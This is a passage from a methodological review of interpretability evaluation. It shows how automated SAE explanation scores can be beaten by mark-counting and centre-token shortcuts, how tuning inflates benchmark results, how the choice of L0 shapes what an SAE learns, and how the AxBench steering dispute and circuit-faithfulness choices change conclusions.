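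5. Show the scorer the explanation and the marked texts, and ask whether the marked tokens in each text fit.
6. Compute balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives accepted and the share of negatives rejected.

Always answering "yes" gets 20 of the 25 items right, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

The choice of test texts affects the score. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that explanations based on a latent's strongest activations often describe those examples well but miss much of what else activates the latent. If the test texts also come from the strongest activations, the score will not reflect these omissions.

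Randomly chosen negatives can be too easy to rule out. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but if only one random text in 1,000 contains the word, the explanation matches every positive and only 0.1% of negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9995. If only a tenth of all uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't", the same explanation is wrong about the other nine tenths.

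EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing used harder negatives, which were texts where the latent does fire but the wrong tokens are marked. The scorer was very bad at rejecting them. With Neuronpedia's easier negatives, a Llama model that Chen tested rejected about 97%.

### Counting the marks

Steps 3 and 4 count tokens differently. A positive gets marks only on tokens above the 30% threshold, but $n$ includes every token on which the latent is active at all. Negatives therefore tend to have more marks. In the GPT-2 runs, they averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for positives.

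Suppose a latent has an activation of 6.0 on the ninth token of a text, 1.2 on the tenth and zero elsewhere. The threshold is $0.3 \times 6.0 = 1.8$, so only the ninth token gets a mark, although two tokens are active. If the 20 positives have 1.6 active tokens on average, $n$ is 2, and every negative gets two marks. Two simple rules can then classify the items:

| Item | Marked tokens | "Yes" unless there are two marks | "Yes" if the ninth token is marked |
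|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Negative | 4 and 13 | No | No |

Both rules classify both items correctly without using the text or the explanation. In one real run, every positive item had one mark and every negative item had two, so counting marks classified all 25 items correctly.

Chen applied the counting rule to 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen latents. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same items. The rule rejects every negative and errs only on the roughly 6% of positives that happen to have exactly $n$ marks.

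This comparison favours the rule, because Chen gives it the value of $n$, which the pipeline calculates from the positives' activations and does not give to the scorer. Chen also tried rules that use only the marks. One answers "yes" if an item has fewer marks than the most heavily marked item in its run. Chen found this rule by exploring the data, so the fair test is a preregistered one on 500 new latents, where the rule reached 0.902 and the language models reached 0.844. An even simpler rule, which answers "yes" if an item's marks form one unbroken stretch, reached 0.913.

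The result is less clear for Gemma-2-2B, for which Chen found only 27 runs covering 12 latents. The counting rule reached 0.981 when given $n$, against 0.794 for the language models. Without $n$, the first rule reached 0.837 and the second reached 0.730. The first rule's score is too uncertain to call it better than the language models.

Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks by rerunning the scoring code. Chen could not confirm the exact version of the code Neuronpedia had used, but the reconstruction reproduced the order of the items in every stored run, so a serious error is unlikely.

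### Centred windows

Cropping text around the strongest activation reveals the answer by putting that activation in the middle. In the GPT-2 sample, 91.3% of positives had their peak on the centre token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979.

Part of that success is an accident of the code, which resets its random number generator before placing the marks. Negatives in a run therefore get their marks in the same places, which rarely include the centre. If the positions were independent, an average of 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would hit the centre about 21% of the time. The rule would then accept about 97% of positives and reject about 79% of negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.88, which agrees with Chen's exact calculation of 0.880. The rule would still score above the language models' average, but it would beat them in only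 523 of the 1,001 runs.

Centring also affects simulation, an older method in which the scorer predicts the activation at every token and is scored by the correlation between its predictions and the real values. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on the centre token of 20 texts and not at all in five others. Predicting 1 at the centre of all 25 texts and 0 everywhere else gives a correlation of 0.89. On Neuronpedia's real examples, the same prediction had an average correlation of 0.73.

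EleutherAI's current software does not centre texts by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a negative text. Only 4.3% of positive texts have a mark there, so a rule that checks only whether this token is marked scores 0.978. SAEBench also centres its texts, but it shows them to the scorer without marks, so these rules cannot be applied.

OpenAI's 2023 data on neurons in GPT-2 XL mix the texts that activate a neuron most with random ones. Chen calculated that predicting each text's average activation for all of its tokens would give a correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions reached 0.160. No scorer could know those averages without the real activations, and recognising the right kind of text is a legitimate use of an explanation. But a single correlation over all the texts cannot show whether GPT-4's predictions also identify the right tokens within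 each text.

### Whether language models use the cues

A language model can ignore a shortcut that would have raised its score. To test this, Chen gave each negative the same pattern of marks as one of the positives. Any rule that sees only the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \mathrm{TV}) ,$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the mark patterns of positives and negatives. It is 0 if the two groups have identical patterns and 1 if they have none in common. If 90% of positives have one mark, 10% have two and all negatives have two, a rule that only counts marks can reach 0.95. With matched patterns, TV is 0 and the limit is 0.5.

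The rules fell to chance, scoring 0.499 for counting the marks and 0.494 for checking the centre token. But the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001 from 0.861. This is good evidence that Llama's score did not depend on the number or position of the marks. Chen could not repeat the test on the other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, because Google had withdrawn it. In the stored runs, Gemini accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark. Gemini may have used that mark as a cue, but texts with off-centre peaks may also be harder to judge.

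Chen did not find that the cues had produced a wrong ranking. One published comparison gave an SAE with 131,000 latents a fuzzing score 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. With Llama as the scorer, matching the marks changed the gap by 0.004. But Llama's scores had not shown the published advantage even with the original marks, so this result is weak evidence about why the larger SAE had scored higher.

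Another test compared the ranking of 49 latents on Neuronpedia's centred texts with their ranking on texts cropped at random positions. The rank correlation was 0.73. By the criteria Chen set in advance, this did not show that centring had distorted the ranking. Chen then added an artificial centre cue to see whether the test could detect distortion, but the cue barely changed the ranking, so the test's sensitivity remains unknown.

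Average scores were higher on the centred texts (0.478 against 0.331), but those texts were also shorter. When Chen varied the two factors separately, shortening the texts from 64 to 17 tokens raised the score by 0.084, while centring them lowered it by 0.006.

### Explanation-free and shuffled baselines

Chen proposes that researchers treat a score as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

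$$\text{score}(f; e) > S_{\mathcal{G}} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(f; \tilde{e}) \le S_{\mathcal{G}} .$$

Here $f$ is the scorer, $e$ is the real explanation and $\tilde{e}$ is a shuffled one, taken from another latent. $S_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the best score that any rule from a list fixed in advance achieves on the same items without an explanation. The first condition detects items that are easy to classify because of how they were constructed, and the second detects scorers that do well whatever explanation they receive.

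Llama's score of 0.861 on the original GPT-2 items fails the first condition because counting marks scores higher, at 0.969. Its almost identical score on the matched items passes because the rules score only 0.5 there. Llama's task was the same in both cases, so failing this condition is a reason to build better items rather than proof that a scorer ignored the explanation.

Chen built simulation items that don't reveal the answer by cutting 64-token windows from web text at random positions. On these items, always guessing that the latent fires on the centre token gave an average correlation of only 0.003 with the real activations. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 latents, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it saw the real explanations, and 0.013 when it saw shuffled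 ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contained information about where the latents fire, and both models used it.

These baselines don't test whether an explanation is precise. An imprecise explanation such as "the word stop" would easily pass both conditions, because it separates the positives from random text and a shuffled explanation would not. Testing precision requires negatives that contain "stop" in other contexts.

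The first condition also depends on which rules researchers think to include. Chen's rules don't use the words in a text, but those words can reveal a lot about the activations. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from Neuronpedia's cropped texts alone, and it scored 0.438 on new latents. The same model trained with explanations scored 0.526. A baseline that uses the text would therefore be much harder to beat than one that always predicts zero or picks tokens at random, and would show more clearly what the explanation adds.

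*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing several explanations and scores for each latent and having people review selected cases. But agreement between scores is less reassuring if they all use test items with the same flaw.

### Pipeline settings and SAE designs

Even a pipeline without these cues may give unstable scores. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change with the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording. They compared these effects with the effect of switching between three SAE designs. Besides fuzzing and simulation, they tested detection, in which the scorer judges whole texts without marks. Their detailed breakdown gives these shares of the variation:

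| Model and score | Text collection | Draw of examples | Explaining model | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia-160M, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Apertus-8B, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus-8B, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Apertus-8B, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |

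The study's main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 11% instead of 15% for the largest share of variation due to SAE design. The settings account for most of the variation in both sets of figures.

This is a strong argument against comparing scores from papers that used different settings, but a weaker one against comparing two SAEs under the same settings, because researchers usually average over hundreds of latents and much of the noise cancels out. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across five draws. Scores for individual latents were much less stable. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which matters to anyone choosing a few latents for steering.

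The large effect of the draw on simulation scores needs another explanation. The average score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With about 240 latents, independent sampling would shift the average by only about 0.02. Something else that affected all the latents in a draw must have changed between draws, so the 50% in the table probably overstates the role of chance in choosing examples.

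van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition they tested. But their version hardly worked in the first place. They scored it by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, and the averages on Pythia-160M were between 0.53 and 0.57. When almost every latent scores near chance, small fluctuations are enough to reorder them. Their negatives seem to resemble EleutherAI's original ones, with the wrong tokens marked in texts that activate the latent, so the finding may not apply to Neuronpedia's version.

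They recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and checking whether the same latents score highest each time. This check would not detect the cues that Chen found, because a cue present in every draw can make a misleading score stable.

### Scoring without a written explanation

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids some of these problems by not using explanations. In its intruder test, a person or language model sees five short texts, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. A latent passes if its examples have something recognisable in common, even if it is hard to put into words.

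Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test on 105 latents from a small language model and averaged 64%. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can stand in for people fairly well on this task. The 2025 version of the study, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared several automated scores with the human results on 56 latents. The correlations were 0.84 for the automated intruder test, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. This comparison favours the intruder test, because the people did the same task.

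The method can also help where concepts are hard to describe. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a protein model and counts a latent as interpretable if the scorer finds the intruder at least half the time.

Leaving out the explanation removes the effects of the explaining model and the wording, but the test still depends on which texts researchers choose and how they mark them. The intruder gets random marks, as many as the other texts have on average, rounded down. Random marks may be more scattered than real ones, so a rule like Chen's unbroken-stretch rule might identify some intruders from the marks alone. Chen did not test these items.

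The intruder test also can't replace explanation scores for people who rely on the labels. If an auditor searches latent labels for "deception", a latent with consistent examples and a wrong label will mislead them. Only a test that uses the label can catch the error.

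## Tuning a method against the benchmark

Every interpretability method has settings, such as the number of latents in an SAE or the strength of a steering intervention. Researchers usually try several values, score each one on a benchmark and keep the best. This biases the winning score upwards, even if they ran every test correctly and reported everything they did.

### The best of twenty equal variants

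Suppose a team trains 20 variants of an SAE that are all equally good. Each score is the true mean $\mu$ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that all 20 scores fall below a value $x$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{20},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal number is below $z$. This formula gives the distribution of the highest score, whose mean is about $\mu + 1.87\,\sigma$. The winner looks almost two standard deviations better than it is.

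The table shows this false gain for different numbers of variants, using the noise that Chanin measured by rescoring a single SAE:

| Variants tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gain in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| SCR, 500 latents ($\sigma = 0.022$) | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents ($\sigma = 0.002$) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

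The SAE's average SCR score was 0.351, so a false gain of 0.041 would look like a 12% improvement. On sae-probes, the same search would produce a false gain of about 0.5%.

A significance threshold designed for comparing two SAEs is too lenient when one of them is the best of many variants. If $\sigma$ is known, an equally good variant beats the old SAE by more than $2.77\,\sigma$ only 2.5% of the time, but the best of 20 such variants does so about 21% of the time.

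In practice, variants usually differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If their true qualities are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, then on average noise accounts for a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$ of the lead. When $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, the highest-scoring of 20 variants leads the average variant by $2.64\,\sigma$, and on average half of that lead is real improvement from tuning.

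The simplest remedy is to score the winning variant again with new random seeds and report only the new score. But this removes only the luck in scoring. A variant may also have had a lucky training run, which produces a better SAE even if the design is no better. The standard deviation between training runs is 0.004 on sae-probes with one latent, so the best of 20 equally good designs, each trained once, would lead the average by about 0.0075. Most of that lead would remain after rescoring, and the team has to train the winning design again to remove it. A variant may also happen to suit the texts in the benchmark, which only new texts would reveal.

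### Real gains on the wrong measure

Tuning can also fail when the gain in the score is real. In the notation used earlier for Goodhart's law, the measured score is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal. For a method with settings $\lambda$, the discrepancy $\xi$ has two parts:

$$M(\lambda) = G(\lambda) + b(\lambda) + \varepsilon .$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ changes from run to run. The bias $b(\lambda)$ is the amount by which the benchmark consistently overrates or underrates the settings $\lambda$. More runs and more test data shrink $\varepsilon$ but leave $b(\lambda)$ unchanged.

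Suppose setting A has a true quality of 0.70 and a bias of 0.05, while setting B has a true quality of 0.66 and a bias of 0.12. Their expected scores are 0.75 and 0.78. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.03, a team that scores each setting once will pick A, the better one, about 24% of the time. If the team averages 100 runs of each, it will almost certainly pick B, the worse one, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

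A held-out test set from the same benchmark would not help either, because B would beat A there too. The team would need a measure with different biases, or a case where it knows $G$.

### False gains where labels are available

False gains are easiest to measure in ordinary machine learning, where researchers can check a chosen setting on new labelled data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. It defines overtuning as the test error of the final setting minus the lowest test error among all settings that had the best validation score so far at some point in the search. This difference is the test error added by continuing to follow the validation score after the search had found a better setting.

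Suppose the test error starts at 20%, falls to 15% partway through the search, and is 17% for the setting with the best validation score. Overtuning is the difference between 17% and 15%, or 2 percentage points. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the starting point, giving $2/5 = 0.4$. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the starting point.

Excluding the runs in which tuning hardly improved test performance (about 38.5% of all runs), about 60% of runs had no overtuning and about 10% had relative overtuning above 1. One study had almost no overtuning, while two others had it in more than half of their runs.

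Schneider and colleagues examined one of the seven in more detail, using 14,400 searches of 500 settings each. The odds of overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 labelled examples than with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages over many ways of splitting the data into training and validation sets, lowered the odds by about 38% compared with a single split. Longer searches increased the risk, but the effect levelled off. These results fit the explanation that overtuning comes from selecting on noise, since more data and repeated splits both reduce $\varepsilon$.

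A more extreme practice is to choose settings on the same test set used for the published score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of this. They used eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, two for images and three for language. In each run, they drew a new split of the data and trained models with 30 random settings. They then picked the model that did best on the test set and the model that did best on validation data, and compared their test accuracy.

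The inflation was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and 1.26 to 2.81 points on RTE, a small language task. It was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark.

That comparison understates the harm from inflation. Averaging over repeated runs reduces noise but not inflation, which always has the same sign. For the language model RoBERTa on RTE, the inflation was 1.26 points and the standard deviation was 1.88. The average of 30 runs has a standard error of only 0.34 points, less than a third of the inflation.

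### Equal numbers of tries

Tuning on the test set changed rankings much less than scores. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. The top model never changed. But when they tuned one model at a time on the test set and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 models rose in the ranking. On RTE, for instance, BERT rose from fifth place to third.

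The selection effect explains both results. If a team tries 20 variants of its own method and 5 of the baseline, selection alone gives its method an expected lead of $1.87 - 1.16 \approx 0.7$ standard deviations. With 20 tries each and equal noise, the two biases cancel. A fair comparison therefore needs equal tuning budgets, including unreported tries.

The cancellation is only approximate because some models gain more from selection than others. On the language task CoLA, test-set tuning raised DistilBERT's accuracy by 0.69 points and XLNet's by 0.20, and DistilBERT moved ahead. Their original scores differed by 0.14 points, so neither ranking means much. Most improvements to SAEs are also small, so unequal gains from tuning could easily decide which design appears better.

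Fregonara and colleagues sampled their settings at random, so no try depended on the results of an earlier one. They warn that people who adjust settings by hand after each result may overfit more. Their evidence also concerns accuracy on labelled tasks, where the test score measures the goal directly. Giving every method the same number of tries does not correct a biased measure. Matching Pursuit SAEs, for example, could get the best reconstruction score under this rule and still have the wrong latents.

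### Choosing L0

Researchers often treat the choice of L0 for an SAE as a matter of preference, and compare designs by how well they reconstruct activations at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values are incorrect because they make an SAE mix features together.

A small example shows why. Two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, both have length 1. Each fires alone on 20% of inputs, both fire together on 40%, and neither fires on the rest, so the true L0 is 1.2. Now suppose the SAE may use only one latent per input:

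| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error with $f_1$ and $f_2$ | Squared error with $0.8f_1 + 0.6f_2$ and $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ alone | 20% | 0 | 0.36 |
| $f_2$ alone | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.400 | 0.088 |

The correct dictionary has more than four times the error of the mixed one, because it leaves out one of the features whenever both are present. If the SAE could use two latents at once, the correct dictionary would have no error. The mixed one would still have some when only $f_1$ is present, since it would need a negative amount of $f_2$ to cancel the unwanted part.

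Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. They generated activations from five perpendicular features with a true L0 of 2, making one feature tend to fire with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each absorbed part of the feature that tended to fire with them. When the correlations were negative, the latents absorbed a negative part instead.

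In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A team comparing designs by mean squared error at this L0 would reject the correct dictionary. Tuning is misdirected here even without selection noise, and more training data would not help because the SAE's mixed latents reconstruct the activations better than the correct ones.

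Reconstruction error doesn't identify the right L0 either, since activating more latents usually reduces it further. Setting L0 too high also made latents mix features, although many stayed correct. Starting too high was easier to repair than starting too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

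### A signal from the decoder

On a language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at how much the latents' directions overlap. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions should be more similar to one another. For an SAE with $h$ latents and directions $w_i$, the measure is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(w_i, w_j) \rvert ,$$

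the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs. In the two-feature example, it is 0 for the correct dictionary and 0.6 for the mixed one. Researchers train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

In the 50-feature test, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11, and it stayed close to the true value when the features overlapped in a 40-dimensional space. With an SAE of only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the L0 of the 25 most frequent features. These results show that the signal works when the features have random or no overlap.

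The evidence from language models is less clear. For Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had an obvious minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range that included its lowest point. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing scores also peaked.

This agreement is encouraging, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels and sparse probing uses only the encoder. But the rule has changed from finding the minimum to finding the bend, and people can disagree about where a curve bends. Sparse probing is also a proxy, so we cannot conclude from the agreement that 200 is the correct L0.

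The measure also assumes that the true features overlap as little as possible. A real model might represent "dog" and "wolf" with similar directions, and a correct SAE would then have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one that separated them artificially.

A team could train SAEs to lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ without finding better features. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, randomly chosen directions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(2304\pi)} \approx 0.017$, although they contain nothing learned. A dictionary of 2,304 perpendicular directions, each repeated 14 times, would score about 0.0004. The metric is more useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0 and were not trained to lower it.

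Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust the signal more for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one, and they advise using it alongside other evaluations where those exist. They base their broader claim, that most SAEs in use have too low an L0, on a quick search of Neuronpedia, where values below 100 are common. The claim is plausible for the models they tested, but they have not measured the right L0 for most other models.

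An SAE may not have a single right L0. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, had much better probing scores than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high.

### AxBench

A dispute about steering shows how hard it can be to tell whether a result comes from a method or its tuning. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each layer they tested in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatically written descriptions of SAE latents.

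GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The averages over four layers were:

| Method | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
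| Prompting | Adds instructions written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a direction for detecting and steering the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the latent with the matching description | 0.165 |
| SAE with labelled selection | Adds the direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

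Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 and concluded in the same work that even simple baselines beat SAEs. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept on ten instructions, choosing the strength on five and scoring it on the other five. This split prevents the false gain that comes from choosing and scoring a strength on the same instructions.

Five instructions are very few for choosing among 14 strengths. The choice is noisy and will often miss the best strength, so the score may understate what the method could do. Prompting avoids this loss because it has no strength to choose. Difference in means had the same disadvantage as the SAE and still scored higher.

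The methods also had different amounts of information. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference in means learned from up to 144 labelled examples of each concept, while the standard SAE had only Neuronpedia's description. Labelled selection, an attempt to correct this, made SAEs much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

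### The rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and found the tag that this share predicted best. They ignored latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output and tags with few posts, then kept the 50 best matches.

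With these labels, SAEs on several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on Gemma-2-9B. They still scored below prompting. The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 sampled descriptions per layer | The 50 best matches |
| Labelled data for the SAE | None, or up to 144 examples per concept | Tagged posts from whole forums |
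| Steering strengths | 14 per concept | 20 per concept |
| Instructions | 5 to choose and 5 to score | 20, with repeated cross-validation |
| Intervention | Add the latent's direction | Clamp the latent to a fixed value |
| Methods run on these concepts | All | SAEs and prompting |

Jørgensen and Hansen say they tuned the strength for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, say they chose the strength separately for every concept, so this tuning probably does not explain the improvement. Clamping probably doesn't explain it either, since it lowered the SAEs' average score from 0.165 to 0.088 in AxBench's own tests.

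In their most useful control, Jørgensen and Hansen themselves steered 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions. The scores were close to AxBench's, so most of the improvement must come from the choice of latents and labels. They also tested the selected latents with their old Neuronpedia descriptions, and the selected latents still steered better than random ones. Some of the gain therefore comes from picking latents that steer well, whatever their labels.

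The team chose the matches on forum posts and scored them on new responses, so this selection does not produce a false gain like the one in the 20-variant example. But the rebuttal shows that some latents steer well, whereas AxBench measures how well SAEs steer towards a typical concept from its list. Fifty latents are about 0.04% of a dictionary with 131,000. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that no latent matches it well.

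When AxBench used labels to select latents, it had to choose one for every concept on the list, even when the SAE had no suitable one. The rebuttal could leave such concepts out, which could explain much of the gap between the two results, although the rebuttal also had far more labelled text.

The choice of concepts also weakens the comparison with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on their own concepts. Prompting also improved on the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The comparison with prompting is fairer, because it used the same concepts for both methods. SAEs came close to prompting on including the concept, but not on the overall score.

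Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 helps explain why SAEs steer poorly, since it can produce mixed latents, which push several features at once. But the rebuttal's main results come from SAEs with an L0 of only about 10, and less sparse SAEs did not do much better. The suspicion could still hold for the rest of the dictionary, because the 50 selected latents may be among the least mixed.

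### Tuning by hand and the held-out forums

Jørgensen and Hansen chose their pipeline's settings partly by hand. They started with sensible values, then checked the steering results and adjusted the settings a few times to raise the concept rating. Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, has remarked that when SAE researchers adjust a set-up until the results look right, they are doing an informal kind of supervised learning. The researcher's expectations act as labels, even if the training procedure uses none. The remark applies equally to people who develop supervised methods or baselines, and it is a reason to count manual adjustments in the tuning budget.

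Manual tuning also makes it hard to tell which change helped. Jørgensen and Hansen adopted a calibrated version of the F1 score to match latents with tags, partly because some tags are much more common than others. The ordinary F1 score had done poorly in early tests. It seemed to work well when they tried it again later, and they suspect this was because they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50.

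To limit overfitting, they tuned the pipeline only on layer 32 and seven forums: academia, biology, history, law, literature, physics and sports. They held out layer 17 and four more forums: chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics. Results varied between forums, but the comparison with prompting was similar in most of them. This is good evidence that the pipeline does not depend on quirks of one layer or a few topics.

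Testing on held-out data can only show whether a result carries over to the conditions that were changed. The tests on the new forums and layer used the same language model, family of SAEs, kind of label and automated judge as the tuning. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs, they could not steer the model well. The positive result has therefore been shown only for Gemma-2-9B, and nobody has established whether the failure came from the Llama model, its SAEs or settings tuned for Gemma.

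The shared judge could also have a bias that no new forum would expose. In one of the rebuttal's examples, the steered model was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then warned against drinking too much alcohol, the concept that the latent was supposed to add. The response scored 1.5 out of 2, although few users would want it. In another, steering towards Spain produced a code example with a comment in Spanish, and the judge scored it zero on whether it included the concept. A trial with students found no clear bias towards one steering method, but it was too small to rule one out.

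A fairer comparison would run LoRA, difference in means and ReFT-r1 on the Stack Exchange concepts, with the same tagged posts and the same number of tries as the SAE. It would also include tags for which the SAE has no good match, and report how many there are.

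## How defensible analysis choices change the conclusion, and preregistration

Two careful teams can reach different conclusions about the same model even if neither tunes its analysis to raise a score. Every analysis involves many small choices, such as which prompts to use or how to switch off a component, and several options are often reasonable. A team can legitimately make each choice once and report the result, but readers then cannot tell how much the result depends on those choices.

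### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reports the full spread of results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the idea in psychology and illustrated it with a published study of 275 women that found fertility affected religiosity in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The original team had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next cycle, who counts as single and whom to exclude.

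Steegen et al. took alternative options mostly from the same researchers' other papers, which gave 120 consistent combinations. Only 7 of them (6%) produced a significant effect, close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect.

A multiverse analysis can also show which choice matters most. In a second study, much of the variation came from how one ambiguous answer was classified: "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice.

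van der Ben and colleagues did something similar for automated explanation scores, although they varied one setting at a time instead of running every combination.

### Faithfulness scores for one circuit

To test whether a circuit can do a task alone, researchers usually ablate the rest of the network, replacing its activations with values that don't carry the relevant information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated the network in the same way. The studies differed in whether they used average activations or activations from a different prompt, and in whether they ablated whole components or single connections between them.

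Miller and colleagues then rescored the circuit for name completion in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the correct and wrong names. Other ablation methods gave scores above 100%, where the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's, and below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives $2/2.25 = 89\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

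Some of these choices change the question. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a Tracr network, whose program is fully known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. If researchers replace its value with the value from another input, nothing changes, so the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. If they set it to zero, the network loses the positions, so the connection does belong.

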